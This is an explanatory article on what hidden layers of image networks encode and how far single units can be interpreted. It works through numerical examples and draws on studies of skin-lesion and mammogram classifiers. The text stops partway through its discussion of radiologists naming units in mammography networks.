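# Hidden-layer features in deep networks and how far they can be inspected in medical image models

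## What a hidden layer is and how it comes to hold features

A deep neural network for images calculates a score for each possible label from the pixel values of a picture. The calculation passes through a handful to hundreds of hidden layers, each of which represents the picture as a new set of numbers. Researchers who inspect these numbers often report that they hold features, such as the shape of a dog's ear in a network that sorts animal photographs or the texture of a mole in one that sorts skin lesions. This matters in medicine because a clinic that uses a model to flag melanomas would like to know whether the scores depend on the lesion or on something else in the photograph. A scientist may also hope that the hidden layers contain a sign of disease that dermatologists have overlooked.

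### From a photograph to a score

Take a photograph of a mole. The familiar skin cancer network that Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) presented in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* accepts images of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input comes to 268,203 numbers. The network is convolutional, which means that most of its layers slide small grids of weights, or filters, across the picture. At each position a filter produces one number:

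a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the values under the filter, the w's are its weights, and b is a constant, the bias. The max step, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces any negative result with zero.

Suppose a 3 by 3 filter for a greyscale image has weights of +1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right, with a bias of −0.5. Across the mole's left edge, brightness falls from 0.8 on pale skin through 0.5 to 0.2 on the mole. The weighted sum is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, and adding the bias gives an output of 1.3. Over plain skin, the outer columns cancel and leave only the bias of −0.5, so the output is 0. Across the mole's right edge, where dark changes to light, the sum including the bias is −2.3 and the output is again 0. The filter therefore detects only edges where brightness falls from left to right.

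Sliding a filter over the whole picture gives a grid of numbers, called a feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* has 96 filters in its first layer, each 7 by 7 pixels. A pooling step then shrinks every map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so a slight shift of the mole changes little. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of 96 maps, so a single number in its output can combine a left edge in one place with a dark patch in another. By the fifth layer there are 256 maps, each 6 by 6, and each number in them depends on a large region of the photograph.

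*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, pictures such a layer as a cube. Two of its dimensions stand for positions in the image and the third for the channels, one per filter. In the literature, "unit" can mean either a single number in the cube or a whole channel. A layer's activation vector is made up of all the numbers the layer produces for one image.

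Near its end, the network reduces the cube to a list of numbers. In the skin network, the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, has 2,048 units. When researchers use a late activation vector like this one as a summary of the image, they call it an embedding. Another set of weighted sums turns the 2,048 numbers into a raw score z for each of 757 disease classes. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of all the e^z values. With only three classes, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The photograph can affect the final probabilities only through those 2,048 numbers, which is a large part of why so many studies examine this layer.

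### Where the weights come from

Nobody chooses the filter weights. In a network trained from scratch they begin as random or otherwise arbitrary values, and training adjusts them with nothing to go on but pictures and labels. For each training image the program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a photograph labelled "melanoma" gets a melanoma probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. Backpropagation then works from the output back through the layers and finds, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight takes a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

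w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over the whole image collection many times. In *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) noted that, as a side effect of reducing the output errors, the hidden units come to represent important features of the task. Features take longer to form in the later layers. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the early layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the later ones took 40 to 50.

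Learned features differ from features that people design. Esteva and colleagues point out that many earlier programs for skin images first had to outline the lesion and extract visual measures that experts had chosen. A simple border measure is the squared perimeter divided by 4π times the area. It equals 1 for a circle and 1.27 for a square, and it increases as the outline gets more ragged. A colour measure could be the spread of the red values inside the outline. People define these measures in advance, so they know what each number means, even if its value for diagnosis is in doubt. Training instead produces numbers that help to tell the labels apart, without specifying what, if anything, each one represents. People call these features learned, or latent, because they are patterns in a layer's activations that came from training and that nobody labelled. The philosopher Emily Sullivan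 similarly writes in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the people who build the networks cannot predict which parts of the data will count most or interpret how training settled on particular weights.

During training, a network will develop a filter for ragged borders, or for anything else, if it helps to separate the labels in the training set. Sullivan mentions a classifier of dogs and wolves that relied on snow in the background. Snow was a confounder, a property that goes with the label in the data without being part of the thing labelled. The hospital of origin can be a confounder in medical collections. If one hospital contributes most of the cancer images, detecting any trace of its camera or cropping habits lowers the loss just as detecting a real sign of cancer would.

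Few medical networks are trained from scratch, because labelled medical images are scarce. Esteva and colleagues started with Inception v3, a network already trained on about 1.28 million everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. They replaced its final layer with one for 757 skin-image classes and trained the network further on skin images, letting the weights in all layers change, which is called fine-tuning. A variant that takes less computation freezes the hidden layers and trains only a new output layer. Zeiler and Fergus did this with Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, and got 86.5% accuracy from 30 training images per class, compared with 46.5% for the same network trained from scratch on those images. Everyday features evidently transfer to new tasks, at least when the new pictures resemble the old. The transfer was weaker on PASCAL, a collection of full scenes,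 where the network scored 3.2 points below the best rival. Some of what a fine-tuned medical model's hidden layers contain is left over from everyday photographs, so finding a feature there doesn't by itself show that training on the medical labels produced it.

Many newer medical models are vision transformers, which don't use sliding filters. A transformer cuts the image into square patches (a 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels) and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, using weights that depend on the image. The embedding is either an extra list that gathers information from the whole image or an average over the patches. Transformers are also the usual basis for foundation models, which a laboratory trains once on a large general image collection and others reuse for many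 tasks, either by fine-tuning them or by fitting a small classifier to the frozen embeddings. The first round of training often uses no labels. For instance, the network may learn to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. Layers, units and activation vectors mean the same thing in these models, but the features come from training on a task other than diagnosis.

### Comparing images by their activation vectors

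Once a layer has turned two photographs into vectors, which are lists with the same number of entries, we can compare the vectors by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It depends only on the angle between the vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two measures can give different nearest neighbours, meaning the image whose vector is closest. If A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3), the distance from A to B is 5 and from A to C is 1.41, but the cosine similarity is 1 for A and B and 0.96 for A and C. A's nearest neighbour is therefore C by Euclidean distance and B by cosine similarity.

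Zeiler and Fergus used Euclidean distance to measure how much a layer's activation vector changed when they shifted or rescaled an image slightly. The first layer's vector changed dramatically, and the seventh layer's changed much less. Esteva and colleagues searched for nearest neighbours among network features, and also used file metadata, to find photographs of the same lesion and keep them from being split between the training and validation sets.

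Another measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), summarizes how well a score separates two groups, such as malignant and benign lesions. Any threshold on the score gives a sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions above it) and a specificity (the share of benign lesions below it). The ROC curve traces these two values as the threshold moves across the full range of scores, so the area under it reflects all thresholds. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. If two malignant lesions score 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the malignant lesion scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The skin network's AUC exceeded 0.91 on each of its main tests. A high AUC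 does not show why the scores separate the groups, since a confounder can also produce one.

### Edges, then textures, then ears

The usual account, in which features progress from edges to whole objects, goes back largely to Zeiler and Fergus. For a random selection of feature maps, they found the nine strongest activations over ImageNet's validation images and projected each back to the pixels responsible for it. The second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours, the third to textures such as mesh and also to printed text, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer map did not fit this progression. It responded strongly to patches with no obvious object in common, and the projection showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

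The standard wording of this account comes from later work on GoogLeNet, an early member of the Inception family, to which the skin network also belongs. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the layers detect edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects, each built from the last. Its layer-by-layer appendix shows the first dog eyes in layer 4a, two stages after simple textures. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports several floppy-ear detectors in GoogLeNet, which respond to ears of different droopiness and length and in different surroundings. Google's *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* adds that detecting a floppy ear raises the probability of the labels "Labrador retriever" and "beagle". People who repeat this account often omit that GoogLeNet is a favourable case, which the Distill article used because its units seemed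 unusually meaningful.

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) counted such part detectors in AlexNet, a 2012 network that is small by later standards. They took 105 kinds of object part with known positions in the images and measured how well filters could find each one. They scored this by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. Several choices made the task much easier for the filters. The images came from the network's own training set, the analysis ignored everything outside the object, a fitted correction moved and resized each response to match the part, and a search picked the best combination of filters. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts passed a lenient threshold of 30. A horse's torso scored 72.3 and a cat's head 59.1, but a cat's ear scored about 20 and a horse's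 ear 6.6. Large parts scored higher than small ones, except for some small parts that are highly distinctive of their object, such as bicycle wheels.

The same study also offers some support for the account. The average score rose steadily from 9.6 in the first layer to 24.2 in the fifth, which fits the idea that parts belong to later layers. When human judges looked at the images that most strongly activated each filter, they matched about 7% of filters per object class to a part, about 10% to some other consistent pattern, and most to nothing. Among the few filters that mattered most for recognising an object, however, 40% matched a part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that this overlap made earlier visual inspections so persuasive. In AlexNet, the order of the account seems to hold up far better than its completeness, and ears seem a particularly weak example. It remains open whether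 GoogLeNet would do better on the same measure, since its ear detectors were identified by inspecting its units.

The 2018 survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* describes the standard progression from oriented edges in early layers to objects in later ones, but warns that the evidence for edges depends on the method. Projecting real images back from the lower layers shows edges, but methods that work from the network itself do not necessarily show them.

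Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who have spent thousands of hours studying individual units, are more confident. In *Zoom In*, they argue that a typical unit, or else a weighted combination of units, can be understood, including those that detect floppy ears. They acknowledge that the field is divided. Nearly everyone accepts that networks have edge detectors, but there is real scepticism about detectors for ears, cars and faces, and some researchers think that networks respond mainly to texture. They attribute the disagreement partly to a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that merely correlates with the object.

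## What it can mean for a layer to encode ears or lesion texture

Olah and colleagues blamed part of the disagreement over ear detectors on unclear language, and the verb "encode" is a good example. Someone who writes that a layer encodes ears may mean any of four things:

- The layer contains information about ears: its activation vectors differ, in some way or other, between photographs with and without them.
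- Ears are decodable: a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can tell from the activation vector whether there is an ear.
- The layer has a selective unit or direction, which responds to ears and to little else.
- Later layers use the ear-related part of the activations, so altering it changes the output.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and draws similar distinctions. Computer scientists often call any hidden layer a representation of its input, while some philosophers reserve the word for states that affect behaviour. A dermatologist who asks whether a melanoma score depends on the lesion's texture is asking about use. Evidence of information, decodability or selectivity isn't enough to answer that question, as some small networks show.

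Suppose a layer has two units, a and b. Each is 1 in half the photographs and 0 in the rest, independently of the other, and a photograph contains an ear exactly when the two differ. Together, a and b determine whether there is an ear, so the layer contains the information in full. But a linear classifier can't recover it, because it can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the output depends only on a, ears make no difference to it, because a is 1 just as often with an ear as without.

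Suppose a layer has two units, and their activations are (3, 1) for every ear photograph and (1, 3) for every other photograph. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 2 for ears and −2 for everything else, so a linear classifier can always separate them. But if the next layer only adds the two activations, it gets 4 for every photograph, and later layers cannot distinguish ears from anything else.

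A perfectly selective unit can also have no effect on the prediction. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer is 1 for ears and 0 for everything else, and its weight to each of three classes is 3. If the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0 without an ear, an ear raises them to 5, 4 and 3. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Baker and colleagues cite a less clear-cut case from a real network, a convolutional network trained only to name object categories. A linear classifier could recover an object's pose from the network's intermediate layers, but not from its input or output layer. An object's category doesn't depend on its pose, but the middle layers may still use pose information to discount the effects of pose. The decoding result therefore doesn't show whether the network uses pose. Finding out requires an experiment that changes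 the image or the activations and checks the output.

### Why information is too weak a test

Information has an exact measure, mutual information:

I(ear; layer) = H(ear) − H(ear | layer)

H(ear) is the uncertainty, or entropy, about whether a photograph contains an ear. It equals 1 bit if half the photographs contain one and less otherwise. H(ear | layer) is the uncertainty that remains once the layer's activation vector is known. With an even split, the layer holds 1 bit about ears if the vector always determines the answer. If every vector leaves the answer only 80% certain, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain and the layer holds 0.28 bits.

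A layer calculates its activations from the pixels by a fixed rule. Anyone who has the pixels can run the same calculation, and so can guess at least as well as someone who has only the activations:

I(ear; layer) ≤ I(ear; pixels)

By the data processing inequality, a layer can contain no more information about ears or lesion texture than its input does, and it usually contains less. No layer therefore contains more of this information than the original photograph, and an untrained layer that loses none of it contains at least as much as a trained one. If "encode" meant only "contain information about", the term would not capture what training adds to a network.

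Training can make the information easier for a classifier to extract. In the network with units a and b, the next layer could contain two ReLU units, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Their sum is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. A linear classifier gets at most three of the four cases right using a and b, but all four using the new units, even though both layers contain 1 bit of information about whether a and b differ.

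*Conditional probing* (2021) measures this kind of usable information relative to a chosen family of probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on a frozen layer. Baker and colleagues point out that processing can increase usable information, though it cannot increase information in the ordinary sense. They give the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity in a form that needs further processing to extract. With a complicated enough decoder, even the retina would count as representing objects, so saying that a layer's features can be decoded means little unless the decoder is known.

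Most researchers choose a linear probe. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect networks to favour linear formats. Each layer starts with weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in a single step. A linear probe can still fail when the information is present, as a and b illustrate.

### The same network with its axes turned

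Selectivity has a different weakness, which is that whether a layer has a unit selective for ears can depend on the choice of axes, and that choice may not affect what the network does.

Let one unit hold the strength of a pointed ear, e, and another the strength of fur texture, f, and let the next layer calculate the score 2e + f. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the two units become

u₁ = (e − f)/√2 and u₂ = (e + f)/√2

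and change the next layer's weights from 2 and 1 to 0.71 and 2.12. The scores come out as before:

| Photograph | Original units | Rotated units | Score in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
| Fur only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Ear and fur | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 3 |

After the rotation, no unit responds only to ears. The second rotated unit responds equally to ears and fur, and the first is 0 when both are present. But the layer still has a direction for ears (equal parts of the two units), a linear classifier can still detect ears, and the score still depends on them.

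In general, multiplying the activation vector h by any invertible matrix Q and the next weights W by its inverse leaves the result unchanged, since WQ⁻¹Qh = Wh. For networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that nearly arbitrary hidden layers are compatible with the same outputs on the training data. As an illustration, they chose weights that arrange the activation vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant.

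Some of that freedom comes from inputs that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose one unit holds disease + hospital, a second holds hospital alone, and the output subtracts the second from the first. A probe would recover the hospital without error, and changing either unit would change the output, but the output does not depend on the hospital. A small change in the weights breaks this cancellation. If the weight on the first unit drifts from 1 to 1.1, the output becomes 1.1 × disease + 0.1 × hospital. Braun and colleagues found that networks whose outputs withstand small random changes to the weights have much less freedom, and the pattern of similarities among their activation vectors has to reflect the task. Robustness to input noise does not restrict networks in this way, and neither does low error on new data.

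ReLU also restricts the choice of axes. The table contains an activation of −0.71, which ReLU would turn into 0, changing the score for the fur-only photograph from 1 to 1.5. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only linear changes of axes that give the same result before or after ReLU for all inputs are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Neither change mixes ears with fur. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes how to compensate for the multiplication. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect.

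The individual units of a ReLU layer form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, so it makes sense to ask what one unit responds to, though the answer may not be simple. The list of numbers that a transformer's layers update and pass along has no privileged basis. Many medical foundation models are transformers, so there is less theoretical reason to expect a single entry in that list to mean anything by itself.

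### Three features in two units

Even a privileged basis can't give every feature its own unit if there are more features than units. Suppose a layer has two units and three features, and each feature has a direction 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for ears, (−0.5, 0.87) for fur and (−0.5, −0.87) for whiskers. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each entry of the activation vector by the matching entry of that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU.

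| In the photograph | Ear, fur, whiskers before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ear and fur | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when three do, they cancel completely. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent and they seldom coincide.

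Elhage and colleagues showed that training can make a layer represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained small ReLU networks on artificial data with five features of varying importance, using a hidden layer with only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units.

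Single units in such a layer respond to mixtures of features. In the three-feature example, the second unit rises with fur, falls with whiskers and is unaffected by ears. Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and have developed sparse autoencoders to split such mixtures into separate features. How much superposition occurs in large networks is a separate question, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy models. Medical images seem to favour superposition because most signs of skin disease are absent from most photographs of skin, but this is only a guess from the theory.

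### Whether there is a true set of features

The features discussed so far were already named, and the only question was where the network encoded them. Someone looking for a sign of disease that nobody has described must also find the features themselves, and it isn't clear how to define a feature. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, but this would include arbitrary mixtures. A third option was to count only properties that people understand, which would rule out discoveries.

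Researchers found a sharper form of this problem in disentanglement, the attempt to give each underlying factor of the data its own entry in the activation vector. Suppose photographs of moles vary in two independent factors, size and darkness, which follow bell curves with the same spread. The sum and difference of the two factors, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow bell curves with that spread. Generating moles from the sum and difference would yield the same photographs in the same proportions, so a program that has only the photographs has no grounds for choosing size and darkness over these mixtures.

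*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a version that doesn't assume normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. The factors therefore can't be recovered without assumptions about the model and the data, though suitable assumptions might still work on real images.

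The team tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six settings of each, 50 random starts and seven collections of simple images such as sprites and toy objects. The random start and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The team found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors, and better disentanglement didn't reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. Unlike a diagnostic classifier, these models learned without labels. But diagnostic labels alone probably wouldn't solve the problem, because a label such as "melanoma" doesn't specify whether the layers before it should keep size apart from darkness.

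In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks with nearly the same output but very different hidden layers. Each network draws one picture by calculating the colour of each pixel from its position. Each hidden unit also produces a value at every position, so its complete behaviour can be inspected as a small image. The first network draws a nearly symmetrical skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second network, which has the same architecture, from random weights by gradient descent until it drew practically the same skull.

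In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it distorted the whole picture.

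The disorder in the trained network remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at its layers along the directions of greatest variation, and when they shifted its weights in random directions, a test that favours no particular axes. They ran both checks in case the network had the same tidy features and only needed its axes turned, like the ears and fur above. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLU.

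Still, these are tiny networks that draw one picture each, and the bred ones got their structure through a long series of human choices, so they can't show that a skin cancer network is equally disordered. They do show that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and differ thoroughly inside. An AUC on a test set is a far weaker check than agreement on every input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly concludes from the skulls that hidden layers that are equivalent on the observed data can behave differently once somebody intervenes on them.

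Elhage and colleagues note that similar units, including curve detectors, appear in many vision networks. This is good evidence that some features are more than accidents of a particular training run, even though many others are mathematically possible. But we cannot infer from curve detectors that lesion features will recur in the same way.

### A unit that fires for ears and for pointed leaves

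Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned three conditions common in the philosophy of representation into tests for whether a neural network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Her examples are language models, but she means the argument to apply more widely.

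A successful probe shows that a layer's activations carry information about a property. The property's entropy minus the probe's expected loss, both in bits, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the property and the activations. To test whether the network uses this information, Harding proposes weakening it as measured by every plausible probe, leaving the activation vector otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the network does worse. Leaving the rest of the vector unchanged is hard because one vector carries information about many properties at once. A layer misrepresents an image when its activation vector leads later layers to treat the image as having a property that it lacks.

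A unit that fires for both pointed ears and pointed leaves illustrates the conditions. Suppose that among 100 photographs, 20 show ears, 20 show leaves and 60 show neither. The uncertainty about whether a photograph shows ears is 0.72 bits, and the unit removes 0.32 bits of this uncertainty. Without the leaf photographs it would remove all of it, so how informative the unit is depends partly on which photographs were collected. If the unit also has a positive weight to the label "fox", and setting the unit to zero makes the network miss foxes, then the network uses the unit.

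If a photograph of holly makes the unit fire and the network labels the photograph a fox, the unit may represent ears and have misrepresented a leaf. Or it may have correctly represented "ear or pointed leaf", in which case the mistake lies in the weight from the unit to "fox". Baker and colleagues discuss the same puzzle for a brain region that responds to faces and, hypothetically, responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged by information alone, the region represents "face or outlet" and never misrepresents anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a notion of information on which a state can carry the information that there is an ear only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that misrepresentation would be impossible if representing something always required information of that kind.

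Whether a unit that fires at both ears and leaves encodes ears or pointed shapes depends on the task. If all the labels are animals, firing at leaves never helps, so it is fair to say that the unit encodes ears and that its response to leaves is an error. If the labels also include "holly", and the unit has a positive weight to that label, firing at leaves becomes useful and "pointed shape" is the better description. In a third network, another unit might fire for leaves and have an equal negative weight to "fox". The two units' effects then cancel for holly, the network makes no mistake, and the units together encode ears although neither does alone. The photographs that excite the first unit could be identical in all three networks.

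Harding calls her conditions building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop the misrepresentation condition because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways serves a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would, and an accurate map can reliably lead someone astray if they line it up with the compass the wrong way round. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about beliefs in language models, also finds the condition redundant for its purposes.

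Yetman instead offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour towards the feature that is robust to small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. For the unit that fires at ears and leaves, the robustness condition partly serves the purpose that misrepresentation did, because a network that labels holly a fox isn't responding very robustly to ears.

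Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city, and a representation of ears should likewise help to explain behaviour on every task where ears matter. But the holly example suggests that an account of representation can't ignore the task entirely, since changing the labels changed the best description of the unit.

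The requirement that the network use the information is harder to give up. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes probing's reliance on information instead of use as a general problem for the method, and Yetman warns that a looser definition would make almost any intermediate state a representation. Baker and colleagues reply that different projects need different notions of representation. An engineer reusing a network for a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it.

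Much of the work with medical foundation models starts from a frozen embedding, before anyone has attached a diagnostic classifier. Lesion texture may be easy to decode from that embedding, but there is no diagnosis yet for it to affect. If two hospitals each fit a classifier to the same embedding, both classifiers have equal access to texture, but perhaps only one will use it.

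## Naming single units from the images that excite them

Researchers who want to know whether a layer has a unit selective for ears usually start by gathering the pictures that make a unit fire most strongly. They then name the unit after what those pictures share. Radiologists have named units in mammography networks this way. The method's weakness is that the name is based on a handful of pictures, while the unit produces a value for every image the network receives.

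### Finding the pictures or making them

The simplest procedure uses existing images. The researcher runs a collection of them through the trained network, without changing any weights, and records the unit's highest activation in each image and where it occurred. The researcher then displays the nine or so images with the highest activations, often cropped or shaded to show only the region that excited the unit, and looks for something they have in common.

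Feature visualisation makes a new image instead. It uses backpropagation, as training does, but holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here a is the unit's activation, x is the pixel values and η sets the step size. The edge filter described earlier had an activation of 1.3 at the mole's left edge. While the filter is active, the derivative for each pixel is that pixel's weight, +1 in the left column and −1 in the right. With η = 0.1, one step brightens the left column from 0.8 to 0.9 and darkens the right from 0.2 to 0.1, which raises the activation to 1.9. A second step makes the left column pure white and the right pure black, which raises the activation to its maximum of 2.5. The resulting image shows what the filter detects, but its edge has much stronger contrast than the mole's.

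The process starts from random noise. For units deeper in the network, plain gradient steps tend to produce patterns that excite the unit but don't look like anything, so programs jitter and rotate the image during the process to make the result more coherent. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that researchers tuned most of the settings for this process on a single network, GoogLeNet.

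### Scoring the overlap with labelled regions

With either kind of picture, somebody still has to choose the name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated that step for convolutional networks. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, which has labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The method then treats each unit as if it were an attempt to outline each concept:

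1. Run every image through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation maps to the size of the images and mark the pixels above the threshold as its active area.
3. For each concept, add up over all images the pixels that are both active and labelled, and divide by the pixels that are active, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
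4. Give the unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

A hypothetical collection contains 42 photographs of 100 pixels each, or 4,200 pixels in all. A unit is active on 21 pixels, or 0.5% of the total, and annotators have marked 35 pixels as ear.

| Photograph | Ear pixels | Active pixels | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| Dog | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
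| Holly | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The other 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 21 | 8 | 48 |

The score is 8/48, or 0.17, so the unit counts as an ear detector even though it misses the dog and fires at the holly. It would still count with an overlap of only three pixels, which gives a score of 3/53, or 0.057, even though 18 of its 21 active pixels would lie outside any ear.

A low cut-off makes sense because the active area is so small. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that fires only inside it can score at most about 0.1. In close-ups where the skin lesion fills 30% of the picture, the maximum score would be about 0.017, and no unit could be labelled "lesion" unless the researcher changed the settings. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off doesn't change how networks rank, although it changes how many units count as detectors.

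The method can only assign names from its label set. A unit that matches a clear visual pattern will still score badly if Broden has no label for that pattern. A medical version would need specialists to outline every sign in advance, and even then it could not name a sign that nobody has described.

To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the 15 image patches that most excited each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They kept a unit only if the workers accepted a description that people had written for it earlier, which left 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer. Workers accepted the automatic names of these units 71% of the time, and a second group accepted the human descriptions 91% of the time. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few names for simple visual patterns.

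Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes of a real network, as the previous section did with two units for ears and fur. A random rotation of AlexNet's fifth layer reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%, without changing the layer's usefulness for classification. The longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than expected from an arbitrary set of axes. Inspecting single units is therefore reasonable, at least in this network. But training choices can weaken the alignment between units and concepts. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of matched concepts, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%.

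### Skin lesions and mammograms

In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*, Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues (2018) trained a small network from scratch on 12,838 dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of skin lesions), 928 of which showed malignant lesions. The network has eight convolutional layers with 240 feature maps in total. The team laid each map over the input photograph in green and tried to relate the green areas to signs that dermatologists check.

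The last two convolutional layers gave the clearest matches. One map was active along the lower border of lesions and another along the left border. Others were active on darker regions inside the lesion, on pale skin or on pinkish skin, and some responded to hair, rulers, gel or reflections. The team found no map that precisely highlighted globules or dots, which dermatologists also look for. The researchers named the maps themselves and don't report how many they could name.

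Some of these matches are weaker than they sound. A map that is active along the left side of a lesion may be detecting only a change from light to dark, as the edge filter does, rather than the irregular borders that worry dermatologists. Van Molle and colleagues take activity on dark regions as a sign of uneven colour, but a uniformly dark mole might excite the same map. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link between the maps and the output. The network was also a modest classifier, with an AUC of 0.75 on 600 test images.

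In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned four ImageNet networks to classify mammogram patches by whether they contained cancer. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, who were also co-authors, then described what they saw in the patches that most excited each unit. The team compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting breast images.

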